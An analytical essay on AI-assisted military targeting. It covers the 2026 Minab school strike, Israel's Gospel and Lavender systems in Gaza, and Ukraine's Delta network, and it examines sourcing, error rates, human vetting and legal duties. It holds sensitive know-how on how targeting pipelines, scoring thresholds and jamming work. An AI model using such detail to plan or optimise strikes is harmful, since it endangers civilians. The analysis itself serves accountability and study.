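Airwars spent months checking names against public sources and has identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured, the Associated Press reports. Iranian state media first reported around 150 deaths and then 168. Also citing state media, the Washington Post gives at least 175 deaths, and CNN gives 168 children and 14 adults. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human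 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Airwars' count is the most reliable because it is based on identified people. It could still be slightly too low, because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, many of the bodies were unrecognisable, and families feared punishment for speaking to foreigners.

### People or software

In March, officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that the United States was at fault and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was more likely an ordinary human mistake. A week later, in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely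 to make this error, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

Militaries have made such mistakes many times without modern AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. In 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

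The account changed in September, when Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon review. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the review listed outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) also lists late updates to satellite images. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

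Bloomberg's account is the better evidence about Minab because its sources knew what investigators had found. Albergotti's sources mostly explained how the military normally selects such a target, and what reviewers "would have" done in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But Bloomberg's sources were describing a document that outsiders cannot read, and "heavy reliance" could mean several things. Officials also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another, since blaming old data protects a platform that the Pentagon had just made permanent, while blaming the platform draws attention away from commanders who ignored warnings.

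If the March account is complete, the strike would probably have happened without MSS. Staff using paper maps and telephones would have taken the same wrong label from MIDB, and the remedy would be to maintain the database and make vetting compulsory. If people relied too heavily on the software, someone who would otherwise have checked a recent image did not, because MSS had already put the site on the list. In that case, correcting MIDB would have prevented this strike, but an error in another source could still get through in the same way.

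Both could be true of the same strike. MSS could take the label "naval facility" from MIDB, attach precise coordinates and place the site high on the list. An officer might then assume from the exact position and high priority that someone had recently confirmed what the building was. But the coordinates would show only where the building stood, and the ranking would be based on the old label. Just Security warns that software could have "laundered" the label in this way, giving it a false appearance of careful analysis.

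The software could have contributed even without automation bias. Suppose a staff can properly vet 300 targets in the time available and software lets it assemble 1,000. Commanders who want all 1,000 must accept less vetting, even if every officer distrusts the software. The compressed timelines in Bloomberg's report would fit this explanation, as would CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings to get enough targets.

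Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a person can approve a target without checking where its label came from. The public still does not know who approved the target, which images that person saw, or whether MSS took the school from an old list or proposed it separately. Nobody has said how many other targets on the list had entries as old. At least some of these answers should be in the MSS logs.

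### The duty of precaution

The duty of precaution requires checking to the extent feasible with the time and resources available. A crew facing an incoming missile may have a minute and one radar symbol to work from, whereas the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building, had commercial satellite images, and could have had years to check the target if they had started early enough.

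A better check would have taken relatively little work. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and recent images of a site and search for it online, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Nine analysts working every day could finish in two weeks. Difficult sites would take longer, but even several times that number of analysts would be a small part of the effort that went into the campaign.

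Just Security concludes that striking the school breached the rule of distinction on its face, because the building was civilian, and that failing to verify an old record would be a separate breach of the duty of precaution. The United States applies a more forgiving standard, under which an attack is lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. How well the target was checked is therefore central to whether the strike was lawful under that standard. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted investigators to establish whether those responsible should have known that the school was there and would be full.

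More layers of approval would not necessarily have helped. A military lawyer who saw only the DIA's label would have had no reason to object, and the estimate of civilian deaths would have been low for what looked like an empty military building.

A breach of the duty of precaution is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent. Just Security argues that a mistake caused by an old database falls well short of intent, and that the American military offence of dereliction of duty would fit better because it can cover negligence. However, a United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes.

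Just Security doubted that commanders could be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification. CNN later reported warnings that the data on many targets were old. Such a warning is weaker than one that a particular building is a school, but commanders who knew that the data were old and skipped the checks would have a much harder time showing that they did everything feasible.

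The timing of the missiles raises another legal question. In Just Security's account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike and called parents, and the second missile then hit that room. On that timeline, officers might have had time to stop the second missile. But the father outside the school heard two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first, and the Associated Press and Airwars found that staff were calling parents before the strike because of the bombing elsewhere. If the gaps were that short, nobody could have assessed the damage between missiles, and the use of several must have been planned from the start.

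In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) returned to the evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* and examined whether the strike violated humanitarian law. They addressed American accountability separately in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. The separation is useful because a state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if prosecutors cannot show that any one person intended it.

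AI may also raise the standard the law requires. When comparing thousands of sites by hand took months, a commander could argue that it was not feasible before every campaign. That argument is much weaker if software can make a first comparison overnight.

### An investigation without a published report

The US military completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment within a week, according to CNN, and these indicated that it had probably hit the school. By 12 March it had opened a formal investigation, Michigan Public (2026) reported. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The investigation was still unpublished in late October.

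The third stage of a damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all available intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, according to CNN's sources, although others who were still planning attacks on Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to explain what had happened. In the Minab case, Cooper testified only that the event "correlated" with an American attack.

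### Using AI to check the targets

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to MSS. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and staff must follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

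These checks address an important part of the failure. The school had an online presence, a visible playground and separate entrances, so a program that compared the official label with recent images and public maps would have had a good chance of flagging it. Software is well suited to checking fixed buildings because the search is tedious, the buildings don't move, and a false alarm usually causes only a short delay.

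The new functions do not correct MIDB. The Yeshiva World reports that MSS cannot change the military's authoritative databases by itself. This limit makes sense because a program that rewrote official records could spread its own mistakes to everyone who uses those records. But if analysts do not enter the correction, planners who use other systems can still get the old label, and MSS has to find the same error again before the next campaign.

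The check also needs evidence other than the old image behind the MIDB label. Public sources help, but some military sites stand next to civilian ones. Many places also have few online records, so a school's absence from a map is weak evidence that a building is military.

A rough example shows how much depends on what people do with the flags. Suppose that a list contains 10,000 fixed sites and that 100 of them are really civilian. The software flags 90 of those 100, and it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 military sites:

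90 + 495 = 585 flags, of which about 15% are correct

If analysts spend an hour on each flag, they need 585 hours, or about 73 eight-hour shifts. That is very little work to cut the number of civilian sites on the list from 100 to 10. But most flags will be false, and a commander in a hurry may learn to override them. If commanders override half of the flags without checking them, 55 civilian sites stay on the list. These rates are hypothetical, because the Pentagon has published none for the new software.

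This is the weakest point of the remedy, because CNN's sources describe commanders doing that with the earlier warnings. One solution would be to block a flagged target until a named person has examined a recent image and recorded a reason for keeping it. Unflagged sites would need some checking too. Otherwise staff may take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is valid, and nobody will look for the ten that the software missed. Both tasks require people, and the Pentagon has cut staff who specialised in them.

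*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a different safeguard, a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A serious objection is that a pause would slow the campaign while an enemy is still firing, but the pause need not cover every strike. After Minab, commanders could have suspended strikes only on fixed targets with old entries until analysts had rechecked them, and continued to attack missile launchers that sensors were tracking at the time.

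The Pentagon could test the new checks fairly cheaply by running them on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only the images and public information available that day. Finding the Minab school would prove little, because the developers knew about it. A more informative test would include other sites that analysts know have changed use. It would count how many of these the software finds, how many military sites it flags by mistake, and how often officers override a correct flag when they have a thousand targets to approve.

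## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

A recent photograph would have shown the planners who put the Minab school on their target list that they were wrong about the building. In Gaza, the Israeli military has also used software to find people to attack, and a photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Israel began bombing the territory on 7 October 2023, after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted some 250. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

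### Buildings and people

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described strikes on four kinds of target: ordinary military sites (such as rocket launchers), tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets were high-rises and public buildings that the military destroyed partly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

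A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes Gospel as an umbrella for hundreds of predictive algorithms. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide where it had dug to bury rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of such work to 30 minutes. An analyst was supposed to vet each recommendation before a senior officer added it to the "target bank", the store of targets ready for attack.

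Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The implied 730-fold increase is misleading because Israel had already struck about 103 targets a day in the 2014 war, before Gospel existed. That rate is based on +972 Magazine's count of at least 5,266 targets in 51 days. Software seems to have mattered more for maintaining the supply of targets. Officers recalled that in 2014 the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after three weeks. In 2023 it struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day, and continued striking after that.

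According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Lavender system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The article is based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

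### How an archive becomes a score

After Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, its intelligence agencies built a common database called "the pool" because units had not been sharing information. The pool solved much of the data access problem that American commands still struggle with. Israel also controls Gaza's telephone networks. According to The Washington Post, the targeting software took in signals from drones, F-35s, underground seismic sensors and intercepted calls, along with phone numbers, social media profiles and lists of known contacts.

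To score individuals, the software has to compare suspects with everybody else, so the archive has to include people whom nobody suspects. Frequent calls to a known militant, for example, mean little if the militant's grocer calls him just as often. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that collecting this data violated Palestinians' right to privacy even before the war.

Human Rights Watch also examined a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or a closely related system. It used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for when analysts have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for and many unlabelled cases. The confirmed examples were known militants, and the unlabelled cases were everyone else, including both civilians and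 undiscovered militants.

The software can learn from this data how likely a person with certain traits is to be on the list of known militants. The standard way to turn that into the probability of being a militant is

P(on the list | traits) = c × P(militant | traits)

where c is the share of all militants whom intelligence already knows. If it knows one in five, c is 0.2, and someone whose traits give a 10% chance of being on the list has a 50% chance of being a militant.

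The conversion works only if the known militants are a random sample of all militants. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people the military now wanted to find. A model trained mostly on commanders would give high scores to people who communicate like commanders. It is also unknown whether a Lavender score of 80 ever meant an 80% chance that someone was a militant.

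The traits were often innocent. A book by Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, suggests raising the rating of people who share a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or who often change phones or addresses. People in a war often change both. One source said the training examples included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, which would train the model to flag civil defence workers' calling patterns as suspicious.

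Storing and searching so much material takes commercial-scale computing. Common Dreams, summarising press investigations from early 2025, reports that Google directly assisted the Israeli military, and that a Google employee warned that the military would otherwise turn to Amazon. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services the following month. Suppliers do not choose the targets, but they can withdraw some of the computing services that a targeting system relies on.

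The archive did not prevent the attack of 7 October, despite its extensive coverage. Two former senior commanders told The Washington Post that the emphasis on technology was a significant reason for this failure. Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

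### From a score to a bomb

Officers set and adjusted the threshold above which a person became a potential target. B. said there was constant pressure to produce more targets, and that the military attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough of them. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included many police and civil defence workers.

The next step was human approval. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the only required check on a junior suspect in the first weeks was that he was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B., one of the sources, said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He spent about 20 seconds on each suspect, listening to a voice to confirm it was male, and checked dozens a day.

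This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. B. said that militants often gave their phones to male relatives or strangers, and that this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people takes

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or about 26 eight-hour shifts. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If all of them had worked on nothing else, they could have finished in about eight days. They did have other work, but the size of the list alone didn't force anyone down to 20 seconds. One officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant simply wasn't worth the manpower.

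Other programs then located the person. One of these, "Where's Daddy?", tracked phones and alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family home. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Three officers said that the military used only unguided bombs against the junior men whom Lavender marked, to save expensive ones. The weapon–target assignment formula gives the same result, because a low-value target doesn't justify a scarce weapon. But the formula counts only the value of targets, not the deaths of everyone else in a house that an unguided bomb brings down.

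### Ten per cent of 37,000

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to +972 Magazine, the military then approved general use of the lists. Applied to the peak figure, the error rate gives

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

It does not give 3,700 people wrongly killed. Many of the 37,000 were never attacked, and nobody has published how many were.

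A model could wrongly mark 3,700 people as militants and still look extremely accurate. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that would be only about one in 600 non-militants.

Chance variation in the sample is a fairly minor problem. If staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the usual 95% margin puts the error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people out of 37,000. The moving threshold could matter much more. Suppose that the sample came from a list of 20,000 high scorers, and officers later lowered the threshold to add 17,000 people, of whom only 70% were militants:

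20,000 × 0.10 + 17,000 × 0.30 = 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 errors

The error rate would then be 19%, although the original check was perfectly sound.

The sample's result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. A Hamas affiliation is broader than membership of its military wing, and one officer asked whether it included a man who had left the organisation, or who helped it without pay. If the staff compared Lavender's selections with files that had also supplied its training data, they would have counted mistakes in those files as correct. The sample also couldn't detect a phone that changed hands the following week.

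Israeli military intelligence now has better data for testing Lavender's accuracy. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, published in August 2025, reports that military intelligence has a list of 47,653 people it considers active militants, drawn from the groups' own captured documents. Comparing that list with the 37,000 people Lavender marked would show how many of them appear in those records. The journalists could not verify the documents, and a missing name would not prove that someone was a civilian, because records can be incomplete, but a large mismatch would be hard to attribute to incomplete records alone.

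### Checking a person and checking a tank

When software labels an object as a tank, an analyst can check the label by looking at the image or having a drone take another. Membership of an armed group is a relationship, which analysts have to infer from calls, contacts and documents, some of them years old. Under the laws of war, people are presumed to be civilians in case of doubt. Human Rights Watch objects that a suspicion score reverses this presumption, since it starts from a person's resemblance to a militant.

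Additional sensors may not help much, because several of them can depend on the same phone. Its contacts raise the owner's score, and officers use its signal to determine that he is at home. They also use phone signals in the neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians are nearby. If he has given the phone away, both his score and his location are wrong. Independent evidence, such as an informant's report or a recording in which the man discusses his role, would reveal the error.

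The Washington Post reports that Israeli military analysts used to need two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the military cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked with none. Vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours. Some soldiers used facial recognition to match images of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they couldn't show whether the person was still an active member.

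An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. One audit found that a program for processing Arabic was less accurate than a human officer.

B. defended the software by saying that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A consistently applied score could limit how much grief and anger distort judgement, but only if the threshold stayed fixed, and angry people under pressure were changing it.

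### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

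Part of this is compatible with the officers' account. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation with more than 100 interviews, also describes Lavender as a database, with phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Six officers said that such databases sometimes held outdated entries. A database can also contain machine-generated scores, and staff who sort it by score get a list of recommended targets. The denial that any system predicts membership is much harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, whose speaker described ranking people and setting a threshold.

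The two sides may also disagree because one is describing the written procedure and the other is describing what some units did. Kingsley found that checks varied from unit to unit. Some officers accepted a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF answered that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

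Three news organisations have published similar testimony about minimal checks, so +972 Magazine's sources are unlikely to have invented the practice. However, the anonymous sources may overlap between reports, and none of the reports can establish how common the practice was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems.

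Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), discuss their analysis, which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That conclusion is strongest for the units that treated a listing as confirmation. Where officers used the score only as a reason to start listening to a man's calls, the legality of a strike would depend mainly on what they heard. Wood and colleagues warn that even then, a system that recommends targets lets people offload the moral work of deciding who may die.

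### The rules that commanders set

At 1 pm on 7 October, the Israeli high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley reports that the limit in earlier wars was usually zero and sometimes five. +972 Magazine's sources remembered a limit of 15 or 20 for junior fighters and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The magazine also cites a US general who said that the limit for strikes on a low-level commander was typically zero in the American campaign against Islamic State.

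No software set these numbers. The order came about two weeks before Lavender's lists were approved, so Lavender cannot be the reason strikes were permissive in the first two weeks. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed were power targets, a category people had defined years earlier.

A rough calculation separates the two causes. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Imagine 1,000 strikes on such houses, with everyone inside killed and Lavender wrong about one man in ten:

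- 900 militants die.
- 100 wrongly marked men die.
- 10,000 other people in the houses die.

Perfect labelling would have cancelled 100 of the strikes and saved 1,100 of the 10,100 civilians, about 11%. The other 9,000 would still have died because commanders allowed the military to bomb junior fighters at home with their families.

The software still mattered. Kingsley reports that the air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days. Permission to bomb any fighter at home has limited effect if intelligence staff can find only a few dozen a week, and automated tools let them find thousands. It is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer said it stopped after a week or two, to save bombs, while another said the list grew to tens of thousands some weeks into the war. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it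 possible* that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

Officers applied the limit of 20 using poor estimates of how many people were in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared current phone use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. In an example from Just Security, a house with ten residents in a half-empty district would count as holding five.

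In November 2023 a strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If 90% of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have predicted fewer than two people inside. Relatives had moved in, however, so the house held 52 people, of whom at least 42 died by the survivors' count. Phones without power and children without phones also lower the estimate. American special operations officers warned the Israelis about the model from November. Israeli officers could not easily discover its errors themselves, because reviews after strikes rarely counted the civilian dead.

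Outdated location data caused other failures. When the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, no one had checked his location for seven hours. He had left, and the strike killed two women. Commanders tightened the rules on 5 November 2023, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, officers needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians.

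### Counting the dead

The intelligence database that +972 Magazine and its partners reported in 2025 also recorded deaths. By May of that year it listed about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably killed, when Gaza's Health Ministry counted 53,000 dead. On those figures,

(53,000 − 8,900) / 53,000 ≈ 83%

of the dead were civilians. The database leaves out fighters whom the military could not identify by name, which would make the true share lower. The ministry's total probably misses many bodies under rubble, which could make it higher. Even the 20,000 militant deaths that Israel's chief of staff claimed in January 2025 would leave the civilian share at about 62%. The military first gave a reply that did not dispute the findings, then three weeks later called the figures incorrect.

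The civilian share of deaths was even higher after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. It was about 94%, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), which used data from the conflict monitor ACLED.

Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since both include deaths from ground fighting and from strikes that no algorithm proposed. They are still evidence against the IDF's statement to The Washington Post that its tools have, if anything, minimised collateral damage. The tools may have reduced harm in particular strikes, but the IDF has published no comparison showing this.

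An intelligence source who accompanied ground troops told +972 Magazine that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." In the later database, a death is treated as certain only if there is a specific piece of intelligence for it. Without this safeguard, a model retrained on the troops' reports would learn to treat almost everyone the army had killed as a militant.

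## Ukraine's Delta network under jamming and deception

Israel controlled Gaza's telephone networks and airspace, so its targeting software had a steady supply of data. In Ukraine, by contrast, the Russian army jams Ukrainian radio links, fires missiles at Ukrainian headquarters and sets out dummy weapons to deceive Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian forces connect their sensors and shooters mainly through Delta, a shared digital map that soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. The map covers the whole war, but local commanders make many of the decisions to strike.

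### What goes into the map

CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Delta to 2016, when engineers from the volunteer group Aerorozvidka began building a map of enemy positions for troops fighting in the Donbas. The Ministry of Defence took over Delta in 2023. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal signed a decree in August 2025 extending Delta to all levels of the armed forces.

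Delta's map combines drone video, satellite images, radar, fixed cameras, intercepted messages and reports that soldiers enter by hand. In 2024 these sources were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, though many were probably repeat sightings. The satellite images cover the occupied territories and Russia. Where units need more detail, they use orthophotos, which are drone photographs corrected to line up with the map. The military added more than 1,700 of these in July 2026, according to *See more, plan more precisely* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

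The sensors include Zvook, a network of microphones costing about $500 per station, which recognises the sound of drones up to 4.8 km away and of cruise missiles up to 6.9 km away. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts its false-positive rate at 1.6%. Microphones emit nothing that the Russians can detect, so Ukraine can leave many of its radars off until Zvook picks something up. When Russia introduces a new drone, the developers need about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software.

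### From a video to a strike

In *Borrow What Works* (2026), James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission assisting Ukraine, describes how crews use the network. An operator watches thirty live drone feeds in an application called Vezha. A recognition program, Avengers, flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. Someone checks the image, labels the object and publishes it on the map with its position, the time and the name of whoever reported it. A nearby unit can then attack, because its commander already has the authority. The attacking crew can message the crew that saw the vehicle to ask whether it has moved.

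Artillery units often use Kropyva, a mapping and fire-control application that exchanges data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it. GIS Arta, another Ukrainian program, passes targets to guns that can reach them. Delta can also send data directly to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system in some of Ukraine's howitzers and mortars.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* describes one strike. A duty officer entered the coordinates of one Russian soldier, and a marker appeared on the map of every unit in the area. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units. The video served as an immediate battle damage assessment.

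The most striking claim about speed comes from Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*. Other published times cover only small parts of the targeting cycle:

| What the time covers | Claimed time | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a target and relaying the data, before Delta | up to 72 hours | Myronenko |
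| Finding and striking a target, with Delta | minutes | Myronenko |
| Detecting one item in video with Avengers | about 2.2 seconds | Ministry of Defence |
| Showing an aircraft on the map after Zvook hears it | usually within 12 seconds | CSIS |

The first two rows don't cover the same steps, and "up to 72 hours" may describe the slow cases. None of the figures comes with a range or the share of targets that escaped. A shared map very plausibly saved hours of phone calls, but we can't tell from these figures how many minutes a typical strike takes now.

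### Local decisions on a shared map

Maven and Delta both put reports from many sensors on one map. They differ more in who may act on those reports. In the Maven workflow, a request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval and then down to a shooter. In Ukraine, Andreasen writes, the commander responsible for an area can usually attack a valid target with whatever weapon is available. Higher headquarters set priorities and restrictions, watch the same map and can redirect the effort.

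This arrangement copes better with losses. Suppose that three drone crews are close enough to a target to attack it, and that each has a 60% chance of being connected and ready. The chance that at least one can attack is

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 94%

If every report had to pass through one headquarters connected only 60% of the time, the chance of one getting through could not exceed 60%. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* uses the term "kill web" for a network with many parallel paths, which let forces route around whatever they have lost. But the 94% figure holds only if the crews lose their connections independently, and one powerful jammer could cut off all three.

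Delta's users could also lose a service that they all share. In 2023 the government allowed Delta to run in a cloud outside Ukraine to protect it from Russian cyberattacks, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). Servers abroad are also out of reach of Russian missiles, but soldiers at the front need an internet connection to use them. They have mostly connected through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. Delta's users make decisions separately but rely on fairly centralised data. Andreasen wants units that adopt Delta to keep local copies of the map so that they can keep fighting while disconnected.

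Local choice also has drawbacks. A crew that attacks the best target it can reach is using the same shortcut as the program that always took the best remaining shot, and the crew can't tell whether another sector needs the weapon more. Two crews may also attack the same truck. Ukraine reduces such conflicts with Mission Control, a shared timetable in which operators enter the time, place and purpose of each flight. In 2024 they used it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. The timetable helps crews avoid jamming each other's drones, but they still choose their own targets.

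Planning is much more centralised for scarce long-range weapons. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that attacks oil refineries deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he has never met. It describes the target, the air defences and the flight minute by minute. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Dispersed control therefore suits the thousands of cheap drones that fly only a few kilometres, but a drone that has to cross a country's air defences needs intelligence from the whole theatre.

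Ukraine is trying to automate more of this planning. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, reports that a new Ukrainian system, Marichka, is supposed to cut battle planning to minutes and take over work that Ukraine still relies on Palantir to do.

Andreasen wants the US Army to license Delta, and describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian team stopped an American armoured brigade. The Ukrainians also had years of experience in drone warfare that their opponents lacked, so the exercise can't show how much of their success was due to the software rather than the people using it.

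### Jamming

Small attack drones need one radio link to carry video to the pilot and another to carry commands back. Jammers drown out these signals with noise. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signals, particularly when a drone descends to attack. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

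Even a working link may be too slow to hit a moving vehicle. Operators told CSIS of delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle driving at 40 km/h covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the vehicle has already left.

Equipment built for earlier wars did badly in these conditions. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies that the Russians could easily jam. Its replacement changes frequency and can navigate by camera when satellite positioning fails. In a 2024 demonstration, another American drone, the V-BAT, first flew on a test range with seven jammers running. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the position for a rocket strike. This shows that a sensor-to-shooter link can survive jamming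 at long range, but it was a single mission with the manufacturer's engineers on hand.

### Camouflage, decoys and false reports

The Ministry of Defence says that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gives a much lower figure in Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. Automatic targeting, he says, catches "less than half of the targets", because they are all camouflaged. (Maven's reported 60% came from tests.)

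The two Ukrainian figures are compatible if camouflage hides many vehicles from the camera altogether. Suppose that 100 vehicles are in an area and 60 of them are visible in the video. Software that finds 70% of those will find

60 × 0.70 = 42 vehicles

which is less than half of the total. Matviyuk was also speaking about a different kind of software, for use in his company's drones.

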